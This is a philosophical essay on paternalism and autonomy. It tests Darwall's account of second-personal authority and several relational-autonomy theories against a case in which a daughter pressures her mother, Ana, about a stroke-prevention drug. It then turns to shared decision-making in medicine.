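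Joseph Raz is closer to Darwall in *Darwall on Rational Care* (2006). He agrees that a life may be good for someone even if she doesn't think it is and it doesn't satisfy her desires. He also agrees that people can knowingly sacrifice their own good for something worth doing, and that well-being is worth pursuing because people are valuable in themselves. Someone could therefore reject Darwall's definition and still accept everything that matters for Ana, namely that her welfare can differ from her wishes and that other people can sometimes see clearly what is good for her.

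### From the toddler to the middle-aged daughter

Darwall says that respect, like care, is directed at the person herself. Someone who cares about Ana relates to her as a being with a welfare, while someone who respects her relates to her as a being with a dignity, which limits what others may do to her. To the carer, Ana's wishes count only as far as they bear on her good, which they usually do, because people tend to be miserable when others thwart them.

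A care ethicist may object that this description leaves out much of what care involves. Noddings's carer takes in the other person's whole way of seeing things, and Tronto's pays close attention to how the person responds to care. But both carers then use what they have learned to decide what to do, as we would expect from Darwall's description.

In Darwall's broccoli example, a toddler's refusal is only evidence about her welfare, but parents should defer to their middle-aged daughter's refusal. He adds that parents may sometimes treat a small child as though she already had a say, because this helps her acquire one.

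The parents might accept that adults do better when they run their own lives, count this heavily, and still conclude that their daughter would be better off eating the broccoli, even if she ate it only because they had nagged her. Darwall says they would almost certainly be wrong, but that their reasoning would already have involved "one or two thoughts too many", because they would have treated the question as theirs to settle.

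The example is easy to accept partly because little is at stake in whether someone eats their vegetables. Ana's daughter is judging a much more serious matter, and she may be right. Darwall's principle has to cover her too, since he thinks a helper who is right can still fail to recognise the other person's authority. He does leave room for conversation. In the 2002 book he says that respect counts against putting "undue pressure" on someone to give up an unhealthy habit, and a single frank talk hardly amounts to undue pressure.

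### Autonomy as a benefit and as a demand

The middle-aged daughter could try two ways to stop her parents from interfering with what she eats. The first is to argue that she will be happier and healthier if they let her choose her own food, which Darwall calls treating autonomy as a benefit. Her parents want her to do well, so if they believe her, they have a reason to stop. But she has only given them advice, and they may weigh it against what they know about the health benefits of vegetables.

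Or she could tell them to back off. She would then be treating her autonomy as a demand and giving them a different kind of reason, which Darwall calls second-personal because it exists only if one person has the authority to address it to another. Her demand gives them a reason only if she has the standing to make it, whereas the vitamins would be good for her even if no one could make claims on anyone else.

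Darwall thinks this standing includes the authority to hold people to account. If the parents go on nagging, anybody may blame them, but their daughter has a further complaint, and they may owe her an apology. He compares this with John Locke's view that in a world without government anyone could punish a wrongdoer, but only the victim could claim compensation. The comparison helps to show why the Kantian charge is more than a complaint about bad advice. Bad advice only needs correcting, but parents who ignored their daughter would have something to apologise for even if they were right about broccoli.

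The two ways of valuing autonomy also give different answers in a case that Darwall adapts from debates about consequentialism, the view that people should always do what has the best results. In this case, if you interfere with A's choice, B will be so shocked that he won't interfere with C's choice in exactly the same way. For example, a woman might bully her brother about his drinking at a family dinner, so unpleasantly that an uncle drops his plan to do the same to his own son. One person is bullied whether or not she goes ahead. If autonomy is only a good thing that there should be more of, it gives her no reason to leave her brother alone, and if two uncles would drop their plans, it gives her a reason to bully him. But her brother can demand that *she* not do this to *him*, and the good effect on the uncle doesn't justify ignoring that demand.

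Darwall thinks the distinction also helps explain a change in economics and ethics. During the twentieth century, many utilitarians stopped aiming at happiness and began aiming to satisfy people's preferences. He suspects they were drawn to the idea that everyone should have a kind of vote on matters that concern them, which has more to do with respect than with benevolence, and that they hadn't changed their minds about what benefits people.

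Darwall argues that anyone who makes such a demand assumes that both sides can accept and act on a reason that rests only on the authority they have as free and rational people, and not on the value of any result. This is his interpretation of what Kant called autonomy of the will.

A sceptic could answer that people may assume they have an authority they lack. The argument is more effective against someone who makes such demands herself. Suppose Ana telephoned her daughter's office every morning to ask whether her daughter had eaten breakfast. The daughter would tell her to stop, and wouldn't think she first had to prove that skipping breakfast was good for her. She would then have trouble explaining why her own "stop" binds her mother while her mother's "stop" is only something to consider. This argument answers a daughter who cares a great deal about her mother, which Miller's argument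 about indifference did not.

### Putting one's own judgment in place of another's

Darwall draws on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who objects to paternalism less because it restricts freedom than because the helper substitutes her own judgment for the other person's, and so fails to treat that person as an equal. As Groll reports, Shiffrin thinks a helper can be paternalistic without aiming at the other person's good. The helper need only think that she knows better about something that is the other person's to decide, or that she could carry it out better.

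Suppose Ana is making a chair as a present for her niece, and her daughter secretly swaps the oak Ana chose for walnut, because the daughter has the better eye. The daughter isn't acting for Ana's good, so this isn't paternalism if paternalism means acting for someone's good. Yet Ana would object for much the same reason she objects to the reminders. This is some evidence that her objection to the reminders wasn't about welfare either.

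Groll argues that Bob's doctor may not substitute her judgment for his because his will is structurally decisive, meaning that once he refuses, what is good for him no longer bears on what she should do. Groll contrasts this with authority about facts. If I know that an expert's claim is false, her making it gives me no reason to believe it, whereas Bob's demand gives me a reason to comply even if I know that what he demands will do him no good.

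Groll is less sure than Darwall that authority explains every case. He imagines an employer, Eleanor, who bans trans fats from the staff cafeteria purely for her employees' health, although they have all told her they object. Many people will think she has wronged them. But it sounds odd to say they had a right to trans fats, and she could have imposed the same ban to save money. Another employer, Zella, introduces the ban after her employees ask for it, but she does so because she is convinced it will be good for them, and she doesn't think she needs their permission. She hasn't treated their will as final either, yet she seems to have done nothing wrong.

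Groll suggests the difference is that Eleanor overrides the employees because she expects them to judge badly, while Zella has no such doubt. On this account, it is wrong to treat a competent person's will as less than final partly because one expects her to judge badly. He offers this as an alternative or a supplement to the appeal to authority. The objection doesn't apply to Carl's surrogate, because Carl can't judge soundly about the tube. It does apply in Bob's case, because Bob can judge soundly even though his doctor thinks he doesn't.

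But sometimes a competent person is about to judge badly, and the helper has good grounds for thinking so. Groll asks why stepping in would then be wrong, and says that answering requires an account of what is valuable about autonomy. The appeal to judgment seems to need Darwall's view to explain this. Ana's daughter may correctly believe that her mother is making a mistake, and a correct belief is not disrespectful. If she wrongs Ana by acting on it, that must be because Ana has the authority to make that mistake.

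### Love that asks for an answer

Care as Darwall described it in 2002 can be entirely one-sided, as when I care about a stranger who never hears of me. He describes love differently in his 2024 book, *The Heart and Its Attitudes*. According to Mason Bizri's (2025) review of the book, Darwall now recognises two groups of second-personal attitudes. Resentment, guilt and indignation are attitudes of the will, through which people hold one another to their obligations. Love, trust, gratitude and hurt feelings are attitudes of the heart, and they too call for a response from the other person. In Darwall's phrase, people who love each other hold, behold and uphold one another. The phrase already appears in the subtitle of his chapter *Love's Second-Personal Character* (2016).

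In a post for OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, Darwall says that the heart wishes to be open to other people in the hope that they will be open in return. This brings love closer to respect. The daughter who stops the reminders but has a cousin bring up strokes may be caring for her mother in Darwall's 2002 sense, because she wants what is good for her mother for her mother's sake, but she is not being open with her. On the newer account, love gives her a reason to stop plotting and talk to Ana.

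It doesn't close the gap, because Darwall thinks that attitudes of the heart invite a response, while those of the will demand one. If the daughter tells Ana how frightened she is and Ana changes the subject, the daughter may be hurt, but Ana has not violated her rights. The nagging can also be open. Suppose the daughter tells Ana every morning, in tears, that she loves her and begs her to take the pill. She is addressing Ana directly and longs for an answer. Ana has already given one, and it is final because she has the authority to demand that the begging stop.

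Mason Bizri doubts that inviting and demanding are so clearly distinct. She thinks people hold one another to expectations that are not matters of right, such as common decency or the ideals of a friendship, and that contempt or disappointment can be fitting when someone falls short. If she is right, Ana could reproach the begging daughter for failing as a daughter, without mentioning rights. Many families would put it that way. But such a reproach comes afterwards, and the daughter could accept that she had been a disappointment and still think the decision was partly hers to make.

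Other philosophers have tried to avoid paternalism by rethinking love itself. According to Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, some Kantians do this by denying that love properly aims at the good of the person loved. Stern and Watts find in the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard an account on which love can have this aim without encroaching on anyone. Darwall's own theory needs neither the Kantians' denial nor Kierkegaard's account. It allows a daughter to want her mother's good wholeheartedly, so long as she doesn't think that wanting it entitles her to decide for her mother.

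### A daughter who values her mother's autonomy

In version (a), Ana has thought the matter through and wants the workshop more than protection from a stroke. Suppose her daughter is a thoughtful carer of the kind Darwall describes, who knows what the chairs mean to her mother and counts running one's own life as a large benefit. We can illustrate her reasoning with numbers, although nobody could really measure such things.

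Ana's daughter sets the harm of a stroke at 100 points. She subtracts 8 points for a year in which Ana loses her workshop and has somebody else run this part of her life. She assumes that the reminders would work. The drug lowers Ana's yearly risk from 5 in 100 to 2 in 100, so it is worth 3 points a year, which is less than 8, and the daughter stops the reminders. If the risk were 20 in 100 and the drug cut it proportionally to 8 in 100, the drug would be worth 12 points, and she would start them again. She would change her mind at a risk of about 13 in 100, or about 27 in 100 if she counted the workshop and her mother's independence at 16 points instead.

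Ana's daughter might try to avoid this by valuing her mother's autonomy even more. If she valued it at more than 60 points, no risk of a stroke would be high enough to make her resume the reminders. But a bad stroke would take away much of Ana's power to run her own life, so anyone who values autonomy that highly must also count a stroke as worse than 100 points, which lowers the risk at which she would interfere. A daughter who wanted her mother to have as much autonomy as possible could even override this one decision to protect hundreds of later ones. Darwall's example of A, B and C suggests what is wrong with that, although it concerns different people. Ana is telling her daughter not to interfere, rather than asking her to produce as much autonomy as she can, and the later decisions are Ana's to put at risk.

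So a carer who counts Ana's autonomy as a large benefit can still wrong her. The clearest case is the daughter who resumes the reminders when the risk rises. The daughter may have weighed Ana's autonomy against the risk correctly, but Ana can still object that nobody asked her to resume them.

It is harder to say whether the daughter wrongs Ana at 5 in 100, when she does what Ana wants. Groll thinks that Bob's doctor disrespects him even when she leaves him alone, if she does so because she has decided that it is best for him. This is convincing if the doctor tells him so. A daughter who announced that she had decided to allow her mother to stop would deserve a sharp reply and probably owe an apology. If she kept the calculation to herself and Ana never knew, it is less clear what she would be apologising for. It seems fairer to say that she hasn't wronged her mother yet, but that Ana's peace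 depends on a calculation that Ana can't see and that might come out differently next spring. On Groll's alternative account, even this criticism would not apply if the daughter trusted her mother's judgment and agreed with her about the chairs.

Darwall limits the authority to refuse. He says people may demand to make their own choices "within certain limits", and that the duty not to interfere can be read as counting against an act without always being decisive. He could therefore allow that Ana's daughter should speak up again if the risk were terrible enough. That would bring him nearer to the care ethicists than Groll's language of silencing suggests. He would still differ from them in holding that the daughter would be overriding a claim Ana has against her, and would have to answer to Ana for it, even if the message that morning saved Ana's life.

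## 1998 to 2020: when a choice is a person's own, and what a helper may then do

Darwall's argument implies that Ana's daughter should defer to her mother's decision. But in version (b), Ana wants the reminders to stop because her husband thinks medicine is weakness, so her daughter may fairly wonder whose decision she would be deferring to. Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice a person's own. This matters to the Kantian charge because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many of them think autonomy is the feature that ought to protect people from paternalism. If Ana's choice isn't autonomous, her daughter may conclude that she is free to ignore it.

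### Hill's deferential wife

Philosophers often test theories of autonomy on Thomas Hill's example of the deferential wife. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she tends not to form interests or ideals of her own, and she doesn't defer to her husband in exchange for his giving way on other things. Andrea Westlund observes that she doesn't seem torn about her deference, which makes her a harder case than a wife who obeys and resents it.

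Ana in version (b) is less extreme, since she runs her own business and misses her workshop. But if her husband came home from a friend's funeral convinced that everyone should take blood thinners, she would go back on them within days, regardless of how that affected her work on the chairs.

### Procedural theories: reflection and endorsement

Uma Narayan has one of the least demanding views of autonomy. She counts a choice as autonomous if the person is a normal adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody is literally coercing her. By this standard, Ana chooses autonomously in both versions of her case, and so does the wife in Hill's example. Narayan keeps the standard low because she wants to limit the state's power to interfere with people's choices. Most relational theorists think it is too low to explain what has gone wrong in the wife's life.

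Procedural theories add a requirement about reflection. For Harry Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own if she wholeheartedly identifies with it, meaning that she has a higher-order desire (a desire about her desires) that supports it. A man fails this test if he gives in to a desire to drink that he wishes he didn't have. Gerald Dworkin similarly asks whether someone can examine her motives critically and accept them as hers. Neither restricts what a person may desire. The wife in Hill's example wants to please her husband and is content to want it, so she passes. But someone would also pass if a hypnotist had implanted both a desire and her hearty approval of it.

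Marilyn Friedman says a woman is autonomous when she acts on wants she has reflected on and endorsed. The reflection needn't be conscious, and feelings can be part of it. Friedman considers a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Staying may put her future autonomy at risk, but she can autonomously value her faith more. Friedman thinks autonomy comes in degrees, with a threshold for counting as autonomous. This woman meets it if her choice reflects what she really cares about, though she is less autonomous than someone who rejects such norms altogether.

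John Christman adds a condition about a desire's history, partly to deal with cases like the hypnotist's victim. On his view, a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it were she to reflect on how she came to have it, even if she never does. Being alienated means judging the desire to be bad or reacting against it emotionally. Christman (2014) writes in *Relational Autonomy and the Social Dynamics of Paternalism* that she must be able to accept her condition in light of its history "without deep self alienation".

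Suppose someone reminded Ana how she gave up suggesting holidays by the sea. Her habit of deferring to her husband would fail Christman's test if this dismayed her, but it would pass if she said that every marriage involves some of that and she would not undo it.

Paul Benson objects that this test works worst on the people whose upbringing has affected them most. His example is an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her classes and has plenty of friends, but regularly feels bad about her looks and spends a lot of time and money on them. She has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance so thoroughly that she probably wouldn't have resisted it even if she had watched herself acquiring it. The same is probably true of the wife in Hill's example.

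A procedural theorist can accept this result. If autonomy is self-rule, people must be able to rule themselves badly, and a theory that denies that choices we deplore are autonomous gives helpers an easy excuse to interfere. That is a good reason to let the student's choices stand, but it doesn't explain why many people feel that her choices aren't quite her own.

### Weak substantive theories: having a voice of one's own

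Some philosophers reply that these women lack a certain attitude to themselves. Benson describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her outbursts as a sign of mental instability. She comes to believe him because she trusts both him and the medical science he appeals to. She can still reason perfectly well, but Benson thinks she has lost her autonomy, because an autonomous person must regard herself as competent to answer for her conduct when others make demands that she would consider appropriate. He calls this a sense of self-worth.

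Westlund thinks autonomy requires a disposition rather than a feeling of worth. An autonomous person holds herself answerable to outside criticism of the commitments that guide her actions. Westlund imagines two religious women who both accept a subordinate place in their families, and she considers only the one who will listen to a critic and reply, even if she remains unconvinced, to be autonomous. Westlund calls her theory formal because it doesn't rule out any particular commitment, but Benson doubts that anyone can hold herself answerable without applying some standard to herself.

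Ana's daughter could find this out by asking her mother why she is stopping the drug. If Ana says, "You'd have to ask your father," she isn't answering for the decision. But if she says that he has usually been right about such things, and that at 68 she would rather go along with him than fight about pills, she is giving a reason of her own, even if her daughter thinks it is a poor one.

Mackenzie's (2008) condition for autonomy in *Relational Autonomy, Normative Authority and Perfectionism* is close to Benson's. A person must see herself as a legitimate source of authority over her decisions, able and entitled to speak for herself, and she can sustain this attitude only if other people recognise her as entitled to do so. In Mackenzie's example, a woman whose husband has just left her feels worthless without him and refuses medical care she needs. Mackenzie does not consider the refusal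 autonomous, because the woman no longer sees her own judgment as worth anything. It would count as autonomous on a procedural theory, since she endorses it on reflection.

Christman points out that the recognition need not come from the people nearby. A runaway slave in the American South lived among people who thought her less than human. She could still plan and carry out her escape if she had taken to heart the recognition fellow slaves had once given her.

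Answerability may still be too easy to achieve. Benson's student could defend her beauty routine with complete confidence, and someone brought up to serve a husband may argue well for doing so. Natalie Stoljar has pressed this objection, and her own theory is meant to avoid it.

### Strong substantive theories: good norms and real power

On a strong substantive theory, some choices cannot be autonomous because of their content. Hill thought that the deferential wife doesn't respect herself as a moral equal. In 2000 Stoljar argued that preferences shaped by oppressive norms about women are not autonomous. If Ana stops the drug because she thinks a good wife doesn't cross her husband, her choice isn't autonomous on this view, even if she has reflected on it at length and can defend it well. In later work Stoljar turned to people's circumstances, and argued that they need the freedom to go against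 such norms without being worse off for it.

Marina Oshana holds that to be autonomous, people must have actual power over the important matters in their lives and direct them according to values they have set for themselves. She says that the deferential wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient." On Oshana's account, a newly freed prisoner who would rather go back to jail is autonomous, since he now controls his own life. Unlike Hill and the early Stoljar, she therefore doesn't restrict what autonomous people may want, but she requires more of their circumstances than either of them does.

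Critics usually complain that strong substantive theories confuse governing oneself with governing oneself well, or with living in a decent society. In *Relational Autonomy and Perfectionism*, Stoljar answers a related worry, that such theories commit a government to promoting one ideal of a good life. She argues that a theory can include external conditions without committing a government to this. Her argument may reassure people who are worried about governments, which is not Ana's daughter's concern.

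### From a verdict to a permission

A helper who doubts that a choice is someone's own can respond in at least five ways. She can *defer* to the choice, *question* the person about it, *offer support* that the person may decline, *change the person's circumstances* to give them more room to choose, or *override* them. The verdicts in the table follow from each theory's condition. The responses are inferences from what is missing under each theory, since most of these philosophers didn't write instructions for helpers.

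| Theory | Ana (a) | Ana (b) | Hill's deferential wife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, Dworkin: she identifies with the desire | Autonomous. Defer | Autonomous if she stands by her deference. Question, then defer | Autonomous. Defer |
| Friedman: she endorses it on reflection | Autonomous. Defer | Barely autonomous, if deferring reflects what she cares about. Question, then defer | The same as Ana (b) |
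| Christman: its history wouldn't alienate her | Autonomous. Defer | Uncertain. Question, offer support | Probably autonomous. Question, then defer |
| Benson: she feels competent to answer for it | Autonomous. Defer | Doubtful. Offer support | Probably not autonomous. Offer support |
| Westlund: she holds herself answerable for it | Autonomous. Defer | Depends on her answer. Question | Almost certainly not autonomous. Question, offer support |
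| Mackenzie: she sees herself as an authority | Autonomous. Defer | Doubtful. Offer support | Not autonomous. Offer support, change circumstances |
| Stoljar (2000): no oppressive norm shaped it | Autonomous. Defer | Not autonomous if she is obeying such a norm. Question | Not autonomous. Question, change circumstances |
| Oshana: she has real power over her life | Autonomous only if she has such power. Defer, or change circumstances | Probably not autonomous at home. Change circumstances | Not autonomous. Change circumstances, occasionally override |

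Overriding appears only once, although half the theories doubt Ana's autonomy in version (b). To get from "this choice isn't autonomous" to "I may override it", her daughter would need an argument like this:

1. Ana's choice is not autonomous.
2. Only autonomous choices bind other people, so this one doesn't bind her daughter.
3. The right to decide therefore passes to her daughter.
4. Continuing the reminders would do Ana good, and nothing gentler would do as well.

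Many philosophers accept the second step, and the debate about paternalism is largely about whether they should. The third step doesn't follow from it. Ana's husband and her doctor also think they know what is good for her. If losing her autonomy meant losing her right to decide, someone would have to explain why that right went to her daughter and not to her husband, who has been making her decisions for forty years.

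The fourth step is doubtful because overriding Ana wouldn't give her what she lacks according to any of these theories. If she hasn't reflected, she needs someone to ask her a good question. If she has stopped thinking that her answers count, she needs people to treat them as if they do, and a daughter who carries on with the reminders is doing the opposite. If her husband has too much power over her, her own bank account or a doctor's appointment without him might help, but a daily message about the pill would give her a second person to obey.

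The daughter also has time. The drug lowers Ana's risk of a stroke by 3 in 100 a year, or about 1 in 400 a month, so a month spent talking adds little risk. A doctor who found her unconscious would have to act at once on his best guess. But the daughter must stop asking at some point, because asking her mother every morning whether she is sure the choice is her own would pressure her just as the reminders did.

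### Khader's argument

Khader doesn't think these distinctions are enough to protect people. Feminists' intuitions about the hard cases conflict, so she asks what feminists need the concept of autonomy to do. It has to describe a kind of character that helps people resist oppression, and also limit paternalism. She argues that a theory fails at both if it makes good social conditions part of what autonomy is.

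She attacks "relational autonomy" in her title, but her argument is against theories like Oshana's, on which two women with exactly the same psychology can differ in autonomy because one of them lives in a fairer society. She leaves out causal theories, on which relationships only help people develop autonomy. She also leaves out Westlund's theory, on which autonomy requires a disposition to answer critics, because that disposition is a fact about the person.

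Khader's main example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. Lydia straightens her hair, spends heavily on clothes and takes care to seem agreeable, because colleagues and clients then treat her as more competent and less hostile. If she stopped, her career would suffer, but by continuing she helps to maintain the expectation. Suppose Lydia used a socially constitutive theory as advice about how to live. If the theory defines autonomy as having whatever opportunities her society currently rewards, she should keep conforming. If it defines autonomy as living as an equal, she should act as though nobody would penalise her, and accept the penalty. Khader thinks feminists should not want to give her either piece of advice.

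Khader makes three arguments about paternalism, the first of which concerns inequality. If autonomy entitles people to make their own decisions, and a fair social position is part of autonomy, then oppressed people are less entitled to run their lives than the people who oppress them. A wife bullied by her husband, for example, would have a weaker claim to decide for herself than he has. The theories Khader criticises make oppressed people less autonomous by definition. Procedural theories can also find them less autonomous if a harsh upbringing has damaged their ability to reflect, but this has to be shown in each case.

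Khader next argues that the usual objection to coercing people for their own good, that it violates their autonomy, doesn't apply if they have no autonomy. If having certain options is part of autonomy, coercion might even provide it. For example, Clare Chambers has defended a ban on breast implants because women may not be free of the pressure to have large breasts while surgeons can still provide implants. Oshana accepts some of this. Khader quotes her as saying that strong paternalism is sometimes necessary to preserve a competent person's autonomy.

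Finally, such theories make it easy to overlook what people lose through an intervention. Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy doing her hair, and a reform takes the practice away. If opportunities and self-government are parts of one good, the reformer can say that Lydia's new options make up for her loss without asking her. Narayan describes women in India who veil partly because their visible modesty attracts visitors to a shrine, and they depend on the shrine's income. An outsider who sees the veil might not know about the income. Khader concludes that oppressed people who resist a reform are often right about what it would do to them, and that reformers who discount the resistance lose this information.

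The argument is strongest against Oshana's theory, in the last row of the table. Suppose that in version (a) Ana's husband takes control of her money and her movements. On Oshana's theory, Ana has lost much of her autonomy, although she reasons as well as ever. If autonomy is what protects people from paternalism, Ana's daughter may now override a decision of Ana's that the daughter had to respect the day before, and Ana would lose this freedom because her husband had already taken away others.

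### Replies

Holroyd had argued for a related conclusion in 2009, in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*. If a theory makes certain social relations necessary for autonomy, Holroyd argues, then whatever those relations are, autonomy on that theory cannot identify the people whom we ought to protect from hard paternalism. One could conclude that such theories are false, or that something other than autonomy protects people. Many of the replies to Khader draw the second conclusion.

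In a chapter of Veltman and Piper's collection, Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into three dimensions. *Self-determination* is having the freedom and opportunities to make important choices. *Self-governance* is having the skills to make choices that fit one's own identity and values. *Self-authorization* is seeing oneself as entitled to do both, which includes being answerable to others, having some self-respect and self-trust, and having others recognise one's standing. People can have each to a different degree. Mackenzie agrees with Oshana that bad conditions damage autonomy, but thinks Oshana went too far in treating them as a failure of self-governance, because some people under severe oppression clearly have plans and commitments of their own.

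On this account, Ana could have little self-determination in a controlling marriage but still be highly self-governing. Her daughter would then know to focus on the marriage rather than on Ana's judgment. Mackenzie adds that when other people's disrespect has weakened someone's capacities, we have a reason to criticise and reform the institutions and relationships that did the damage, but the damage alone doesn't justify interfering with her choices.

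Khader answers that dividing autonomy into dimensions doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. If a reform would give a woman more opportunities against her will, Mackenzie has to say that self-governance comes first. But then self-governance looks like the core of autonomy, and the rest could simply be called opportunity. Khader also finds the theory odd in some cases. It implies that a girl whom sexism had kept out of an advanced maths class would be exercising one part of her autonomy if she walked into it by mistake.

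Defenders of these theories have also proposed grounds other than autonomy for protecting people from coercion. Khader reports that Mackenzie has suggested rationality, Stoljar harm, and Oshana freedom from interference. Khader objects that liberals mostly value non-interference because it lets people run their own lives, so these proposals still rely on autonomy unless someone can produce an independent principle.

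Darwall's account of authority looks like such a principle, because Ana's standing to make demands doesn't depend on how many options she has or how she came to have her wishes. A relational theorist who adopted Darwall's view could say that Ana's marriage has taken away much of her autonomy but none of her right to refuse. Khader might still object to the word "autonomy" because of how governments and charities use it. That objection is fair, but it concerns only the word and doesn't show that the position is wrong.

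Christman reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He says that if autonomy is the basis of respect, it must be all or nothing for that purpose, because bars to paternalism cannot vary in degree. Similarly, people who pass a driving test by a single mark may use the same roads as those who pass easily. Friedman can therefore say that the wife in Hill's example is less autonomous than her neighbour without giving her husband, or a social worker, any more say over her than over the neighbour. Mackenzie likewise notes the common assumption that autonomous people have the right to decide even when they decide unwisely.

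Christman's main contribution is to show that helpers can cause the lack of autonomy they then use to justify intervening. He imagines Irina, a young woman who has just escaped forced prostitution in a foreign country and may go back to the brothel. An aid worker wonders whether to stop her. On the usual approach, the worker first assesses whether Irina is autonomous and then decides whether to intervene. But if he is condescending to her, he may destroy her remaining confidence in her own judgment. She then fails the assessment, and he is permitted to intervene as he originally wanted. Leaving her alone when she needs someone to talk to could have the same effect.

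Christman concludes that helpers must promote autonomy as well as respect it. The aid worker should think through Irina's options with her, and he may not override her merely because he disagrees with her values. This is demanding, and Christman admits that deciding when the process has gone far enough is a matter of judgment. His conclusion also suggests, though he doesn't say so, that nobody should gain authority over a person from a weakness they helped to cause. This rule would disqualify Ana's husband. It would also count against her daughter if years of fussing had taught Ana not to trust herself.

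In the most recent reply, Humphries argues that constitutive theories cannot support paternalism because it requires a kind of power that conflicts with autonomy as these theories define it. To override Ana regularly, her daughter would need power over her, which on a theory like Oshana's would itself reduce Ana's autonomy. Humphries also accepts that many of us are less autonomous than we think, but sees this as a problem with the world, not the theory.

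This reply is persuasive about a daughter who takes charge of her mother's life. It is less persuasive about a single intervention that leaves someone with more control than she had before, which is the kind Oshana was willing to allow. It also treats the loss of autonomy as a reason against overriding someone's choice that a large enough benefit could outweigh. Bob, Groll's patient who refused the feeding tube, would object to his doctor doing any such weighing.

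### From overriding to judging

Suppose Ana's daughter accepts all this. She stops the reminders in version (b), asks her mother one honest question, and doesn't mention her belief that the choice is really her father's. She has not overridden anyone, but some philosophers, including Westlund, think that even denying that a competent woman's choice is her own can be disrespectful, at least when the only evidence is her social position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two recent papers, by Daventry (2021) and Stoljar (2024), which argue that such a judgment does not by itself imply disrespect.

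Daventry and Stoljar seem right about this. Friends often suspect each other of acting out of fear or habit, and a friend who never noticed would not be paying much attention. The judgment becomes objectionable when the daughter makes it selectively. Suppose Ana took the drug every day because her husband told her to. Her choice would be no more her own than it is in version (b), and every theory in the table that gives reason to doubt her autonomy there would give reason to doubt it here. Yet her daughter would probably be relieved and ask no questions. If she questions her mother's autonomy only when Ana refuses, she is really judging whether Ana has chosen well.

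How far the Kantian charge has shifted therefore depends on what the daughter thinks her judgment entitles her to do. If she thinks she must respect only autonomous choices, the charge has shifted entirely from "you overrode me" to "you decided that my choice wasn't mine", and Ana is worse off, because a theory about her marriage is harder to argue with than a text message. If every competent adult has the same right to decide, the daughter's doubts give her a reason to talk to her mother but no right to overrule her. Ana could still complain of some condescension, but her daughter would have to respect her refusal. Ana would also still depend on someone judging her competent, and for a patient that is usually a doctor.

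## 2008 to 2026: relational autonomy in medical decisions

Before a doctor judges whether Ana is competent, he has influenced how well she can decide through what he explained, how he listened and whom he let into the room. Writers on medical ethics have used relational autonomy to work out what doctors should do differently. They mostly agree that patients need more help with their decisions, but they say less about what should happen when a patient has had that help and still refuses treatment.

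### From standing back to helping

In *Physician recommendations and patient autonomy* (1996), Quill and Brody describe an extreme form of the older approach, which they call the "independent choice" model. Doctors present the options and the odds but withhold their own experience and advice to avoid influencing the patient. Quill and Brody object that this confuses autonomy with independence, and wrongly assumes that any influence from a doctor makes a patient less free to choose. In *Beyond individualism* (2017), Dove, Kelly and colleagues find that much medical ethics assumes people are independent, self-interested and good at calculating their own gain. The independent choice model would suit such people, because they would need only the figures to decide.

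Doctors can also stand back to avoid an awkward conversation. In *Relational autonomy in end-of-life care ethics* (2020), Gómez-Vírseda and colleagues report a complaint that some doctors use respect for autonomy as an "excuse" when patients or families ask them directly for guidance.

In *Supporting Patient Autonomy*, Entwistle, Carter and colleagues (2010) argue that doctors should worry less about independence and the moment of decision. How clinicians treat patients day to day affects what patients think of themselves and how well they can choose later. Hirsch (2023), in *Relational autonomy and paternalism*, retells an example of this from the philosopher Carolyn McLeod. Hospital staff treat a woman's miscarriage as trivial and leave her alone with her grief. Nobody overrules her, but she begins to doubt her own experience and may trust herself less when she next makes a decision about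 pregnancy. McLeod concludes that respecting patients' autonomy includes strengthening their confidence in themselves.

That is a lot to ask of a doctor with ten minutes per patient. For *The more you know, the more you realise it is really challenging*, Entwistle, Cribb and colleagues (2018) interviewed 26 British clinicians, looking for tensions in helping people with diabetes or Parkinson's disease to live, and die, well on their own terms. If Ana's doctor is responsible for her confidence as well as her heart, he has a reason to take an interest in much more of her life, including her marriage, and she may not want him to.

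### Shared decision-making, step by step

Most clinics that want to do more than hand over information turn to shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient work through a decision together. Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, set out a version for teaching doctors. It has three steps:

1. *Team talk.* The doctor tells the patient that there is a choice to make, offers support and asks about her goals. The suggested script is "Let's work as a team to make a decision that suits you best."
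2. *Option talk.* They compare the alternatives, and the doctor explains the possible harms and benefits in a form she can use.
3. *Decision talk.* The doctor asks what matters most to her, and they arrive at a decision that reflects her informed preferences, with his experience as a guide.

The doctor and patient can go back to an earlier step or spread the conversation over several visits, and the doctor should listen actively throughout. The model also allows for patients who want to know the options but don't want full responsibility for choosing.

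Ana's doctor could steer her at every step without telling her anything false. In team talk, if she says she wants to stay well enough to work, he might write down "avoid a stroke", which would make her workshop look like an obstacle to her own goal. In option talk, he can say that the drug prevents about three strokes a year among a hundred women like her, or that it cuts her risk by 60 per cent, which sounds far more impressive. In decision talk, he might take her disagreement as a sign that she isn't properly informed yet and keep explaining, and she may eventually agree just so she can go home.

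The doctor can still give his opinion. If he tells Ana that he would take the drug himself, and makes it easy for her to disagree, he is giving advice. One rough check is whether he would go to the same trouble if she were leaning the other way. If Ana agreed at once to take the drug for life, a doctor who was only helping her decide would still ask how she felt about working with chisels.

In *Towards a shared and supported decision-making model*, Pujol, Foley and Hogan (2025) warn that in the care of dying patients, too, doctors who sincerely believe in patient autonomy may still steer people towards what the doctors think best, and that everyone may then call the result a shared decision. They also point out that shared decision-making fits best where several options seem equally reasonable. Ana's doctor doesn't think stopping the drug is as reasonable as taking it, so he may feel the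 method doesn't apply to her, although hers is the kind of decision that most needs protecting.

The philosopher Jonathan Lewis has questioned the usual justification for shared decision-making. Lewis (2019) disputes the claim that it respects relational autonomy, and Lewis (2020), in *Getting Obligations Right*, examines how it is supposed to respect autonomy at all. Part of the difficulty is that "shared" can mean two things. If it means that both people must agree, Ana's doctor can block her decision. If it means that they talk and then she decides, a Kantian has no objection, but her authority comes from the rule that she decides, not from the sharing. Elwyn and colleagues seem to intend the second meaning, since the decision is supposed to reflect the patient's preferences. Pujol and colleagues say explicitly that patients keep the final authority.

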